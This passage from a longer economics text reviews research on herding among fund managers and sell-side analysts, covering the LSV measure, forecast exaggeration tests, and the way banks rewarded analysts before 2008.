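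Kohn's point about employers is harder to dismiss. A bank's owners had every reason to stop their staff from ruining it, and its directors, unlike a fund's clients, could demand to see its positions. If the directors looked and shared the traders' optimism about housing, deferring the traders' pay for ten years would have changed little, because the traders would still have expected to collect it.

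## Measuring herding among fund managers

A manager who fears trailing her peers, or being wrong alone, should tend to buy what they buy and sell what they sell. Economists can look for this pattern because American funds regularly report what they own. *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) introduced the statistic most researchers have used since, now called the LSV measure. It measures how much more a group of investors trades on the same side of a stock than would be expected by chance.

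### Counting buyers and sellers

For one stock in one quarter, let B be the number of managers who added to their holdings and S the number who cut them. The measure is

H = |B/(B + S) − p| − AF

where p is the share of purchases among all the changes that the managers made that quarter, across every stock. Comparing with p rather than with one half allows for quarters in which clients hand over new money and managers buy more of almost everything. AF adjusts for chance. It is the average gap between B/(B + S) and p that would arise if each manager independently bought with probability p.

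Suppose ten funds trade a stock in a quarter when half of all trades are purchases, and eight of the ten buy. The raw gap is 0.80 minus 0.50, or 0.30. Ten funds deciding by coin toss would split five and five only about a quarter of the time, and their average gap would be 0.12. Subtracting this adjustment leaves 0.18 as the herding measure. An even split would have given −0.12. When nobody herds, the positive and negative values average to zero over many stocks. The adjustment is 0.25 when only two funds trade and 0.04 when a hundred do.

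Lakonishok and colleagues applied the measure to 769 American pension funds, run by 341 managers, from 1985 to 1989. The average was 0.027, which later writers give as 2.7, and the median was 0.001. These low figures surprised the researchers, because the managers competed for the same clients and the same company evaluated them all, which should have made herding more likely.

A measure of 2.7 means that if purchases and sales are equally common overall, 52.7% of the managers trading an average stock are on one side and 47.3% on the other, after adjusting for chance. The unadjusted split is wider. If 100 managers trade a stock, chance alone produces an average split of about 54 to 46, and herding of 2.7 widens it to about 57 to 43. Lakonishok and colleagues also found that other managers' trades in a stock explained less than 1% of the variation in whether a given manager bought or sold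 it.

### Higher figures for small stocks and for Korea

Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers (1995) applied the same measure to mutual funds, and *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices* (Wermers, 1999) extended the work to nearly every American mutual fund over twenty years. Borensztein and Gelos studied funds that invest in developing countries. Kim and Wei, and separately Choe, Kho and Stulz, studied foreign investors in South Korea around its 1997 financial crisis. The table gives their results, most of them as Bikhchandani and Sharma report them.

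| Study | Investors | Period | Data | LSV measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakonishok and colleagues | 769 US pension funds | 1985–89 | Quarterly | 2.7 |
| Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers | 274 US mutual funds | 1974–84 | Quarterly | 2.5 |
| Wermers | Nearly all US mutual funds | 1975–94 | Quarterly | 3.4 |
| Borensztein and Gelos | 467 emerging-market funds | 1996–99 | Monthly | 7.2 |
| Kim and Wei | Nonresident investors in Korea | 1996–98 | Monthly | 6 to 16 |
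| Choe, Kho and Stulz | Foreign investors in Korea, before the crisis | 1996–97 | Daily | 21 to 25 |

Herding in the American studies was above average in the stocks of small companies. Among the pension managers, the measure was 6.1 for the smallest fifth of stocks and 1.6 for the largest, though the smallest fifth accounted for only 1.3% of the changes in holdings. Wermers found 6.2 for the smallest stocks, and 8.1 when he counted only cases where funds were mainly selling them.

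Both informational and reputational herding could explain why fund managers herd more in small stocks. There is less public information about small companies, so a manager has more to learn from what others do. She may also worry more about how a small stock looks to her clients. As Lakonishok and colleagues remark, keeping IBM when others sell it is probably fine, but holding an obscure stock that has collapsed is embarrassing. Window dressing, in which managers sell such stocks just before they report to clients, is probably not a major cause, because Wermers found that funds herded about as much when selling in the last quarter of the year as in the other quarters.

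The Korean figures are harder to compare with the rest. Choe, Kho and Stulz knew only each investor's nationality and type, so they treated every trade as coming from a different investor. A foreign fund that split an order into ten purchases would have looked like ten funds buying together. Their herding measure fell somewhat in parts of the market during the crisis, to a range of 16 to 26, while Kim and Wei found a small increase that could be due to chance. The emerging-market funds herded about as much in crises as in calm periods. Panic therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the high figures.

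The measure can also be low when managers lean noticeably toward buying or selling the same stocks. Suppose managers have a 60% chance of buying in half of all stocks and a 40% chance in the other half. If thousands of managers traded each stock, the measure would be close to 10. If only ten did, it would average 2.4, because chance alone produces a gap of 0.12 and the lean raises it only to about 0.15. The pension fund result is therefore compatible with a moderate lean in stocks that few managers traded. In stocks that at least 50 mutual funds traded, a 60–40 lean would have produced a measure of about 5 or more, but Wermers found 3.2. Those were mostly large companies, where he would have expected less herding anyway.

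### Copying or common news

If eight of the ten funds in the example had bought because a well-known analyst upgraded the stock that morning, the measure would still be 0.18, though none of them had copied another. It would also be 0.18 if one fund had bought first and the other seven had followed. Wermers had only the funds' holdings at the end of each quarter, so he could not see which had traded first.

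Shared news contributes to herding. In *Analyst Recommendations, Mutual Fund Herding, and Overreaction in Stock Prices* (2009), Brown, Wei and Wermers found that between 1994 and 2006 mutual funds herded into stocks that analysts had upgraded and, more strongly, out of stocks they had downgraded. Kim and Wei found that foreign institutions herded more readily in the 19 Korean stocks that the *Wall Street Journal* regularly covered. Funds run by the same company may also share research. When Wermers counted each fund family as a single trader, the herding measure fell from 3.4 to 2.2.

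Fund managers can also appear to herd when they are responding independently to the same price. Whenever one person buys a share, another sells it. Suppose a rumor frightens thousands of small investors into selling a sound company, and ten fund managers independently notice that the shares are cheap. The managers' purchases will produce a high reading, although the small investors herded. Hirshleifer and Teoh therefore argue that a researcher has to control for price or show which group started the movement.

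The measure can also miss real copying. A fund manager who drops a planned purchase because her rivals have passed on the stock is herding intentionally, but she makes no trade, so she isn't counted in B or S. The measure also doesn't reflect how much each fund trades. If five funds each buy $100 million of a stock and five each sell $1 million, their combined net purchases are $495 million, but the measure is −0.12.

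Wermers tried to correct for size in 1995 by comparing changes in each stock's share of the funds' portfolios. He repeatedly split 274 mutual funds at random into two halves and found a correlation of about 0.19 between the changes in the two halves. His measure of herding rose with the number of funds trading a stock, whereas the LSV measure fell slightly. But a stock's share of a portfolio also rises when its price does, even if nobody trades. Wermers used average prices to allow for this, but Bikhchandani and Sharma were not sure that he had removed the effect.

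Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that the low American figures mostly rule out strong spurious herding, which is surprising because managers all see the same earnings announcements and forecasts. Intentional herding was never likely to show up, since managers seldom learn what others are doing with a particular stock soon enough to copy them within the quarter. Managers can more easily see others moving into an industry or a country, but when Lakonishok and colleagues treated each industry as a single stock, the measure was only 1.3. They could not test for movements into or out of the stock market as a whole, because all their funds held almost only shares.

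### Following across quarters

Funds' holdings become public within weeks of the end of a reporting period, so a manager who wants to copy others can do so in the next quarter. Sias (2004), in *Institutional Herding*, found that institutions' demand for a stock in one quarter was positively related to their demand in the quarter before. Part of this relationship came from institutions continuing their own earlier trades, as a large fund does when it spreads a purchase over several months. The rest came from institutions following one another.

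Fund managers may seem to follow one another only because they are all buying stocks that have recently risen, a strategy called momentum trading. Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers found that this strategy was closely linked to herding among mutual funds. Funds that herded more also performed better, but the relationship disappeared after controlling for their purchases of recent winners. Sias, however, found that little of the herding in his data came from momentum trading, and that institutions' demand depended more on their earlier demand than on earlier returns. He concluded that institutions were probably inferring information from each other's trades. This dependence on earlier demand is better evidence of imitation than a high LSV measure, though some funds may simply take longer than others to act on the same news.

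Kodres and Pritsker used daily records of large traders in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. They split each type of institution into two groups and tested whether one group's trades helped predict the other's. They found herding in 13 of 29 combinations of institution and contract, including dealers and foreign banks trading currencies. Even in those 13, imitation explained only a small part of the traders' behavior. A dealer's futures trade may offset something he holds elsewhere, so two dealers whose futures positions move together may not be taking the same risk overall.

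Imitation is easiest to see when one investor's trade becomes news. Hirshleifer and Teoh report that when filings revealed that Warren Buffett had increased his holdings in American Express and PNC Bank, the shares rose 4.3% and 3.6%. He had already bought the shares, so the rise came from other people learning of his purchases. They also cite studies in which employees' retirement plan choices depended on those of their coworkers. These cases show that people follow others when they invest, but not how often one professional manager follows another.

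### The spread of returns

Christie and Huang took another approach in 1995, using only share prices. They reasoned that if investors drop their own opinions and follow the market when it moves sharply, the returns on individual shares will cluster around the market's return. On a day when the market falls 5%, three shares might fall 4%, 5% and 6% if investors were herding, and 1%, 5% and 9% if they were still judging each company separately. In American data, returns spread out more during large market movements. Christie and Huang took this as evidence against herding, and found the same when they compared companies only with others in their industry.

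Richards objected that the test can detect only one kind of herding. If investors rush out of all shares at once, the herding shows up in the fall of the whole market, which the test leaves out. An increase in the spread may also have little to do with herding. Suppose one company's shares usually move half as much as the market and another's move one and a half times as much. When the market falls 2%, they fall 1% and 3%. When it falls 10%, they fall 5% and 15%, so the spread is five times as wide even though investors' opinions of the two companies differ no more than before. Hirshleifer and Teoh point out that nobody has a clear standard for what the spread should be without herding.

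Richards's objection matters for the mortgage boom, in which the suspected herd moved into a whole class of securities. If buyers stopped examining the securities and paid more for all of them, the effect would show up mainly in the general level of prices.

### Whether herding moves prices away from value

Even real copying may be harmless to the market if the leaders are well informed. Wermers reasoned that the price of a stock bought by a herd should rise and then fall back if the herd had poor reasons for buying, but should stay up if it had good information. He found that stocks bought by herds earned 4% more over the next six months than stocks sold by herds, mostly because the stocks sold performed poorly. The difference was much larger among small companies, and in the second half of the period he studied it was significant only for them. He saw no sign of a reversal, so he concluded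 that herding helped prices adjust to news and that the managers were probably acting on information rather than protecting their reputations.

On Wermers's evidence, funds typically did well by joining the herd, at least for six months. This contradicts Jeff Vinik of the Magellan fund, who had told his investors in March 1996 that it was "critical not to be part of the herd". Nofsinger and Sias measured herding by annual changes in the share of each company that institutions owned, and they found no reversal over two years either.

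Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo (2011) studied longer-lasting herds in *Institutional Trade Persistence and Long-Term Equity Returns*. They used American institutions' holdings from 1983 to 2004 to identify stocks that institutions as a group had bought, or sold, for several quarters in a row. After about two years, the stocks institutions had kept selling had done better than the ones they had kept buying. When the run had lasted three quarters, the difference was 0.15 to 0.22 percentage points a month for holding periods of two years or more, or roughly 4 or 5 points over two years.

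The effect was concentrated in smaller companies and was much stronger after 1993, perhaps because institutions had become a larger part of the market. Their share rose from about 30% in 1983 to 64% in 2004. Brown, Wei and Wermers also concluded that funds trading on analysts' revisions had destabilized prices in a period that began in 1994, the last year of Wermers's original sample.

A reversal doesn't show why managers kept buying. Dasgupta and colleagues raise the possibility that managers relied on old news or unknowingly traded against company insiders who knew more. Clients moving money in and out of funds might have forced the trades, but the results were similar when the researchers left out mutual funds, which are most exposed to such flows. Their other explanation is that managers were protecting their reputations. Jean-Claude Trichet, then governor of the Bank of France, gave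 a version of this in 2001, saying that some market operators had decided it was "better to be wrong along with everybody else" than to risk being right or wrong alone.

In *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding* (2010), the same three economists showed how this motive could produce both the short-run gains and the long-run losses. Their model includes fund managers who care about their reputations, traders who care only about profit, and dealers with enough market power to charge more than an asset is worth. Suppose several managers have bought. Like Sam, a manager with a bad signal doesn't want to reveal it, so she won't sell. A manager with a good signal thinks the asset is worth 90, but being seen to buy is worth another 3 to her career, so a dealer can charge her 93.

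The next trader is probably another fund manager, if there are enough of them in the market. If he has a good signal, he pays even more, because the previous manager's purchase was further good news. If he has a bad one, he stays out instead of selling. The price therefore tends to keep rising for a while, as Wermers observed. But when the asset's true value becomes known, the managers on average turn out to have paid too much. The longer the run of purchases, the larger the eventual loss.

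Traders who care only about profit see that the price is too high, and they sell if they have bad signals. Dealers can still overcharge because each trader in the model faces a single dealer. The economists get similar results with competing dealers who dislike risk, so a monopoly isn't necessary, but something must stop other investors from trading until the overpricing disappears. Mortgage securities met this condition because they were hard to bet against.

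### The surveys' verdict and the evidence from bonds

In 2001 Bikhchandani and Sharma concluded that investment managers in developed countries did not herd significantly, and that those who did herd tended to be momentum traders. They expected more herding in emerging markets, where companies disclosed less and information was expensive. They also complained that most researchers had measured clustering without testing a particular theory of why it happened. Hirshleifer and Teoh reviewed much the same evidence two years later and agreed that herding in the average American stock was weak. They gave more weight to influences that trading records don't show, such as conversation and the example of famous investors, and wanted researchers to study whether beliefs spread locally from person to person.

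Later work has weakened the 2001 conclusion in two respects. Sias found that institutions follow one another from quarter to quarter, and the long-run reversals suggest that persistent herding can misprice smaller companies. Neither finding shows that herding is a large force in the biggest stocks, where Cipriani and Guarino's structural estimate was also low. In *Herding in financial markets*, Spyrou (2013) found parts of the evidence still inconclusive after more than twenty years of research. He called for better methods and noted that economists knew relatively little about herding outside the stock market.

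Cai, Han, Li and Li helped fill that gap in 2019 with a study of American corporate bonds. They found much more herding than earlier researchers had found in shares, especially when institutions were selling. Selling herds temporarily pushed prices too low, particularly for risky and rarely traded bonds and during the global financial crisis, while the price changes that accompanied buying herds tended to last. Corporate bonds are closer than shares to the mortgage securities of 2006, since they trade less often and mostly through dealers. But the damage in the study came from investors selling together, and the question about the mortgage boom is why so many kept buying.

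## Whether analysts copy one another

Sell-side analysts publish their opinions, whereas records of a fund manager's holdings show what she bought but not what she thought it was worth. When an analyst forecasts that a company will earn $1.08 a share this quarter, the figure and its date are public, and the company later reports its actual earnings. A researcher can then check which forecasts the analyst could already see and whether hers was too close to them or too far away. Analysts can also copy one another more easily than fund managers can, because fund managers seldom learn of a rival's trades in time. Analysts' buy and sell recommendations are just as public but harder to check, because companies report no figure to compare them with.

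### How a weak analyst could gain by copying

Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, showed why a forecast may not be an analyst's honest opinion. In his model, analysts earn more if clients think they are skilled, so weak analysts try to appear skilled.

Suppose a respected analyst has forecast earnings of $1.10. Helen, who is less able, does her own research and gets $0.90. Her research isn't very reliable, so she should give it a weight of only one quarter, which makes her best estimate $1.05. But her clients know that able analysts tend to reach similar figures, and $1.05 might make her look weak, so she publishes $1.09.

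In Trueman's model, analysts also keep their forecasts too close to what investors already expected, even when they have nobody to copy.

Helen's forecast can still be useful, and its bias misleads only investors who take it at face value. Those who know that she reveals only a fifth of any disagreement can work back from $1.09 to $1.05.

### Signs of conformity

In *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (1999), Graham looked for copying among people who sell investment advice by subscription. According to Bikhchandani and Sharma, he compared 5,293 recommendations made by 237 newsletters between 1980 and 1992 with those of the *Value Line Investment Survey*, the best-known publication of its kind. Each recommendation was to increase or reduce the proportion of a portfolio held in shares, and he recorded whether it was in the same direction as Value Line's.

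Newsletters whose writers had high reputations or low ability were more likely to move with Value Line. Graham argues that a writer with a high reputation has more to lose by being wrong alone, and one with low ability has less private information worth acting on. The results held after he allowed for newsletters that recommend whatever has recently gone up, but some of this may still have been spurious herding. Jaffe and Mahoney, who applied the LSV measure to newsletters' choices of individual stocks, found about as little herding as Lakonishok and colleagues had found among pension managers. Newsletters may follow a leader more in deciding whether to own shares than in deciding which shares to own.

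Welch (2000), in *Herding among security analysts*, studied about 50,000 recommendations made by 226 brokers from 1989 to 1994. Each rated a stock on a five-step scale from strong buy to strong sell. Welch estimated how often analysts would have moved from one step to another if they had ignored one another, and found that both the consensus and the two latest revisions by other analysts influenced an analyst's next revision.

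The two influences seemed to have different causes. Recent revisions had more effect when they turned out to predict the stock's return, so analysts were probably responding to new information. The consensus had no more effect when it was right than when it was wrong, which Welch took as a sign that analysts follow it without having much information. That inference may be too strong, because other researchers have found that the level of a recommendation, unlike a change in it, does not predict future returns. If so, the consensus is right mostly by luck, and an analyst could not have known when to follow it.

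Welch also found that the consensus influenced analysts more when the market was rising. A given number of favorable recommendations would therefore have represented fewer independent opinions in a boom than in a slump.

In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) examined what analysts risk by disagreeing with the consensus, using the forecasts of 8,421 analysts on 4,527 companies from 1983 to 1996. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus. Bold forecasts did little for a beginner's prospects even when they proved right.

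Beginners behaved as if they understood this. They stayed closer to the consensus, revised their forecasts more often and published later, which gave them time to see what others had said. Chevalier and Ellison found a similar pattern among young fund managers. Together, these findings are good evidence that following the consensus was safer for junior staff, as the second premise of the argument about the crisis requires.

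In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) classed each forecast as bold or herding. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate in the past, had more experience or worked for a larger broker, and less likely if they covered many industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate. This suggests that good analysts say what they think, while weak ones follow other analysts.

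An analyst who knows little should stay close to the consensus. If the consensus is $1.05 and her own evidence leads her to raise her forecast from $1.00 to $1.03, a researcher who looks only at the distance between her forecast and the consensus will wrongly class her as a herder.

### Evidence that analysts exaggerate

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, set out the problem in a short formula. Let c be the consensus and y the figure an analyst would reach from her private information alone. She publishes

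f = ky + (1 − k)c

where k is the weight she gives her own information. Let h be the weight it deserves, given how reliable it is. She is honest if k equals h, she herds if k is smaller, and she exaggerates if k is larger. The square of her distance from the consensus is on average proportional to k²/h, so it depends on both her ability and her honesty.

Suppose the consensus forecast is $1.00, and two analysts each have private information that points to $1.20. The weaker analyst should give hers a weight of 0.10, which makes her honest forecast $1.02, but she uses 0.15 and publishes $1.03. The better analyst should give hers a weight of 0.50, which makes her honest forecast $1.10, but she uses 0.40 and publishes $1.08. The weaker analyst has exaggerated and the better one has held back, yet judging them by their distance from the consensus would suggest that the weaker one is herding and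 the better one is bold.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, got around this by comparing forecasts with the earnings companies later reported. Suppose an analyst's honest estimate is $1.10, which is above the consensus. Earnings should be above that estimate about as often as below it. If she publishes $1.08 because she is afraid to stand out, earnings will be above her forecast more than half the time. If she publishes $1.15 to attract attention, they will usually be below it. The test therefore measures how often forecasts above the consensus prove too high and forecasts below it prove too low. A rate under one half is evidence of herding, and a rate over one half is evidence of exaggeration.

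Bernhardt and colleagues average the rates for the two groups, which protects the test against unforeseen shocks. If a recession cuts companies' earnings, perhaps 70% of honest forecasts above the consensus will prove too high and only 30% of those below it will prove too low, but the average is still 50%. Shared information doesn't distort the result either. Ten honest analysts who have read the same report will publish similar forecasts, but those forecasts are no more likely to be too high than too low.

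By this test, analysts exaggerate. Zitzewitz (2001) had reached the same conclusion with a different method in *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*. He estimated that analysts' forecasts differ from the consensus by about 2.4 times as much as their evidence justifies. An analyst whose evidence justified a forecast 5 cents above the consensus would typically publish one 12 cents above it.

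Chen and Jiang's own results, from 1.37 million forecasts by 5,306 analysts between 1985 and 2001, are less one-sided. The table shows how often a forecast overshot, meaning it went too far from the consensus, and by how much on average for each 10 cents of distance from the consensus, after allowing for each company's usual forecast error.

| Forecasts | Share that overshot | Average overshoot per 10 cents from the consensus |
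|---|---|---|
| Above the consensus | 67.4% | 7.5 cents |
| Below the consensus | 41.2% | −1.4 cents |
| All | 50.6% | 1.9 cents |

Overall, the forecasts overshot by only 1.9 cents in 10, which means that analysts multiplied their differences by about 1.2, half of Zitzewitz's figure. But this result combines analysts with good news, who exaggerated it, and analysts with bad news, who moved down less than their evidence warranted. General optimism would produce some of this pattern, though Chen and Jiang argue that it doesn't account for all of it.

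A less able analyst may exaggerate her differences from the consensus to imitate able analysts, who do stray further from it on average. A striking forecast also brings in trading commissions, and Chen and Jiang found more exaggeration in heavily traded stocks, where commissions are larger. Some analysts may just be stubborn. According to *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, an analyst whose unusual quarterly forecast proves wrong then adjusts her forecast for the year by less than a colleague who had stayed near the consensus.

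These findings count against Trueman's model as a description of the average analyst, but they don't rule out every kind of herding. An analyst who moves from $1.20 to $1.10 out of honest respect for her colleagues' opinions is herding intentionally, but she would still pass the overshoot test, because it detects only people who give others' opinions more weight than they deserve. In an informational cascade, Claire rightly ignores her own signal. A group of analysts could therefore pass the test while depending on very few independent opinions.

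*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment to measure how much forecasters depend on one another. On a website that collects earnings forecasts from professionals and amateurs, the researchers hid other people's forecasts for randomly chosen stocks. People who saw more of the other forecasts put less weight on their own information. This made individual forecasts more accurate but the group's average less accurate, as the cascade model predicts.

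### What the market makes of a recommendation

The overshoot test needs a reported figure to compare with the forecast, so it can't be used on recommendations. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, a 2007 draft of a paper published in 2010, Jegadeesh and Kim used share prices instead. They reasoned that if analysts dislike standing out, one who moves away from the consensus must have strong evidence, so prices should react more to her recommendation than to one that moves toward the consensus. If analysts only reported what they had learned, the price reaction should not depend on where the consensus was.

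Jegadeesh and Kim collected 49,255 changes of recommendation between 1993 and 2005, each of one step on the five-step scale. On average, share prices rose 2.0% relative to the market on the day of an upgrade and fell 3.1% on the day of a downgrade. Each further step from the consensus added 0.75 percentage points to the reaction, so an upgrade that ended one step above the consensus moved the price about 1.5 points more than one that ended a step below it. The effect was stronger for downgrades, which suggests that analysts particularly dislike being alone in giving bad news. They also avoid giving it, as only 5.7% of recommendations were to sell in another study that Jegadeesh and Kim cite.

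Another possible explanation is that an analyst who moves toward the consensus is only catching up with what her colleagues have already published. Investors would then learn little from her even if she had no wish to conform. Jegadeesh and Kim got similar results when they left out changes made within three days of an earnings announcement, and when they left out those made within five days of a change by another analyst. These exclusions address analysts who respond to the same news at once, but not those who take a month to respond.

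If the researchers are right, analysts herd in their recommendations but exaggerate in their forecasts. Both could be true, since an analyst can attract attention with a high earnings forecast and still hesitate to be the only one telling clients to sell. When the news was bad, analysts were slow to lower their forecasts below the consensus and slow to downgrade a stock that others liked. Fear of standing alone could explain this, but a wish to please the companies they covered, or their own firms' bankers, could explain it equally well.

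Herding in recommendations does not seem to have misled investors for long. The extra reaction to an unusual recommendation came on the first day and was about the same size two months and six months later. If investors had been slow to allow for herding, the reaction should have grown. *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011) describes a common account of the dot-com boom, in which analysts talked up internet shares to keep pace with their peers and so fed demand. Jegadeesh and Kim doubt that herding destabilizes prices in this way, because investors discount it. But investors can't correct for a warning that no analyst has published.

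Analysts may also have more reason to follow each other when a company is hard to understand, and an outsider might easily mistake the resulting agreement for confidence. Hirshleifer and Teoh cite a study by Kim and Pantzalis that found more apparent herding in forecasts for companies with several lines of business. They also report what a director of Thomson/First Call, which collected forecasts, told Congress in December 2001, after the energy company Enron collapsed. He said that when analysts couldn't disentangle a company's accounts, their forecasts were closer together than for the average large company.

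### Who herds

The researchers disagree about which analysts conform most, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | How it measures conformity | Who conforms more |
|---|---|---|
| Graham | Moving the same way as Value Line | Newsletter writers with high reputations or low ability |
| Hong and colleagues | Forecasts close to the consensus | Inexperienced analysts |
| Clement and Tse | Forecasts that are not bold | Inexperienced analysts, those with poor records and those at small brokers |
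| Zitzewitz | Less exaggeration of private information | Experienced analysts |
| Jegadeesh and Kim | Price reactions to recommendations | Analysts at large brokers, with no difference by experience |

In the best-known contrast, Graham found the most herding among people with established reputations, while Hong and colleagues found the most among the young. Both findings can be right, because a reputation gives an analyst something to lose but also protects her job.

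Suppose an employer thinks a beginner has a 50% chance of being able, as Ruth did at the start. That estimate rises to 62% if her next call is right and falls to 29% if it is wrong. A veteran in the same job has been right in eight of her last ten calls, so her employer puts the chance at 87%. Another right call would raise it to 92%, and a wrong one would lower it to 73%.

An employer who fires anyone below 40% will fire the beginner after one mistake but keep the veteran. Hong and colleagues found this pattern in their data, and it should make beginners cautious. But the veteran can gain only 4 points and lose 14, while the beginner can gain 12 and lose 21. If pay rises steeply with reputation, the veteran may be the one who prefers to copy others, as in Graham's case, especially if she suspects that her good record was luck. Which of them copies more could therefore depend on whether an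 analyst worries more about being fired or about losing a high salary.

To test why analysts copy one another, a researcher has to separate the effects of ability, reputation and job security. Experience is a poor proxy for any one of them, because analysts with long careers have more practice and longer records, and many weak analysts have already left. Brokerage size is also a poor proxy, because a large broker may hire abler people, give them a reputation to protect or put them under more pressure from its bankers. This may be why Clement and Tse found bolder analysts at large brokers, while Jegadeesh and Kim found more timid ones.

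Chen and Jiang made the most careful attempt to separate ability from reputation. They measured ability by how often an analyst's forecasts pulled the consensus toward the earnings the company later reported. This measure depends on which side of the consensus she chose, not how far from it she went, so she can't improve her score by exaggerating. They measured reputation by her record up to the date of each forecast, after removing the part her ability explained.

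Among analysts with similar records, the less able exaggerated their differences from the consensus more. For every 10 cents by which a forecast exceeded the consensus, an analyst at the 25th percentile of ability overshot by about 8 cents more than one at the 75th. Analysts with better records also exaggerated more than others of similar ability, and the corresponding difference was about 5 cents. Chen and Jiang concluded that analysts know roughly how good they are, and that the weaker ones take risks to stand out.

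This explains why able analysts look bold when researchers measure how far forecasts are from the consensus. They go further from it because they know more, although they exaggerate less. But it sharpens the conflict with Graham, by whose account someone with a high reputation and little ability should be the most eager to follow the consensus. In Chen and Jiang's data, such a person is the most likely to exaggerate. The results may differ because newsletter writers and analysts do different work. A newsletter writer who tells readers to leave the stock market makes one conspicuous call, whereas an analyst publishes many quarterly forecasts, and clients may soon forget an error of a few cents.

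Even researchers who allow for private information disagree about how experience affects analysts' forecasts. Zitzewitz found that beginners exaggerated more than veterans, while Chen and Jiang found that veterans were more inclined to inflate good news and play down bad news. None of them could observe job security directly. Dismissals show which analysts were at risk, but employers may base them on knowledge of an analyst's ability that doesn't appear in her forecasts. A better test would need analysts whose jobs suddenly became safer or less safe for reasons unrelated to their work.

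## What analysts and credit raters were rewarded for before 2008

Analysts' forecasts and recommendations are public, but pay records are better evidence of what analysts gained from them. Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011) obtained such records from an unnamed leading Wall Street bank for *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* The records cover about 34 analysts a year from 1988 to 2005, so they end just before the years when a warning about mortgages would have been most useful.

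### What set an analyst's pay

The median analyst at the bank earned about $400,000 in 1994, $1.15 million in 2001 and $650,000 in 2005, all in 2005 dollars. Nearly all of the change came from bonuses, which rose from 46% of total pay in 1990 to 84% in 2002. The bonus pool grew when share trading and new share issues were plentiful, so analysts as a group earned the most in booms.

Groysberg and colleagues then looked at how the bank divided the pool from 1994 onward. Comparing analysts with one another can mislead, because able analysts tend to get the important companies, the admiring clients and the high pay. So the researchers also compared each analyst's pay across years.

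| Difference in the analyst's record | Effect on pay, comparing all analysts | Effect on pay, comparing the same analyst over time |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked as a star in *Institutional Investor* magazine's poll of investors | +61% | +16% |
| Listed by the *Wall Street Journal* as a top stock-picker | +23% | +11% |
| $1 million more in share underwriting fees from companies she covers | +7% | +6% |
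| Covers companies worth 10% more in total | +1.7% | +0.7% |
| More accurate earnings forecasts | None detected | None detected |

The magazine ranking mattered for analysts' pay because of the votes behind it. Once Groysberg and colleagues controlled for the number of votes an analyst received, star status added nothing to pay. The voters were fund managers and other institutional clients, who held similar votes to decide how to divide their trading commissions among banks. The bank was therefore paying analysts for bringing in commissions and underwriting fees.

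The result on accuracy held under five measures of forecast error. The bank's research director said of forecast accuracy, "I have never tracked it". He considered an analyst good if clients listened to her and paid for her work, even when she got earnings and share prices wrong. Interviews at eleven large banks gave similar results, as did a second bank's pay records for 1988 to 1993.

The bank measured analysts' stock-picking over one year at a time and paid little for it. An analyst whose recommendations had gained 30% could expect about 2% more pay the next year, compared with 16% more for a place on the *Wall Street Journal*'s list. The bank's measure also counted only "buy" and "strong buy" recommendations, so an analyst who correctly told clients to sell a mortgage lender's shares would not have improved her score.

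### Accuracy over a career

Ordinary forecasting errors didn't affect an analyst's bonus, but an analyst who made very bad ones could lose her job. Groysberg and colleagues found that analysts who moved to a less prestigious firm, or stopped publishing forecasts altogether, had made larger errors than others who covered the same companies.

Mikhail, Walther and Willis (1999), in *Does Forecast Accuracy Matter to Security Analysts?*, found that analysts were more likely to leave their jobs if they were less accurate than their peers. Neither the absolute size of their errors nor the profits from their recommendations made a difference. Pandit, Willis and Zhou (2012), in *Security analysts, cash flow forecasts, and turnover*, later confirmed that relative accuracy protects analysts' jobs. An analyst could therefore be badly wrong without risking her job as long as her peers were equally wrong,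 which is the condition that makes Sam copy Ruth.

In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000 and recorded who moved into or out of the ten most prestigious brokerage houses. They ranked the analysts covering each company by accuracy, gave the best a score of 100 and the worst 0, and averaged each analyst's scores over three years.

Such a ranking can penalize an analyst who is right too early. Suppose five analysts cover a bank. Four forecast earnings of $5 a share every year, while Laura, who distrusts the bank's mortgages, forecasts $3. The bank earns $5 in each of the first two years and $1 in the third. Laura scores 0, 0 and 100, an average of 33. The other four tie every year and average 54. They missed by $4 in the third year, but their scores are the same as if their forecasts had been only a few cents less accurate than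 Laura's.

This accuracy score predicted analysts' careers, although employers didn't use it. Analysts in the bottom tenth were about 62% more likely than others to drop out of a top brokerage house and about half as likely to move up to one. Hong and Kubik doubt that employers checked forecast records directly. They think employers more likely judged an analyst's general grasp of companies, which her forecasts also reflected.

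Optimism also helped. Among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were most often above the consensus were about 90% more likely to move up to a top house, which made their chance about 5% a year, compared with an average of 2.7%. Optimists at top houses were 38% less likely to move down. When an analyst's employer had underwritten the companies she covered, accuracy seemed to matter less and optimism more, though these estimates are imprecise. Accuracy also mattered less in the boom years from 1996 to 2000.

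A reward for optimism is different from a reward for agreeing with the consensus. If every employer prefers optimists, analysts will all lean towards optimism even if none of them reads the others' forecasts. This is spurious herding by Bikhchandani and Sharma's test. Employers' preference for optimists would also make a bold forecast safer above the consensus than below it.

### Helping the investment bankers

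Employers favored optimistic analysts partly because of their other businesses. The large banks earned fees by selling companies' new shares to investors, and a company choosing a bank wanted to know what the bank's analysts would write about it afterward. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, cite surveys in which about 75% of executives said the bank's research department and analyst were key factors in their choice. Analysts who helped win this business could get bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* published an internal Morgan Stanley memo stating that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

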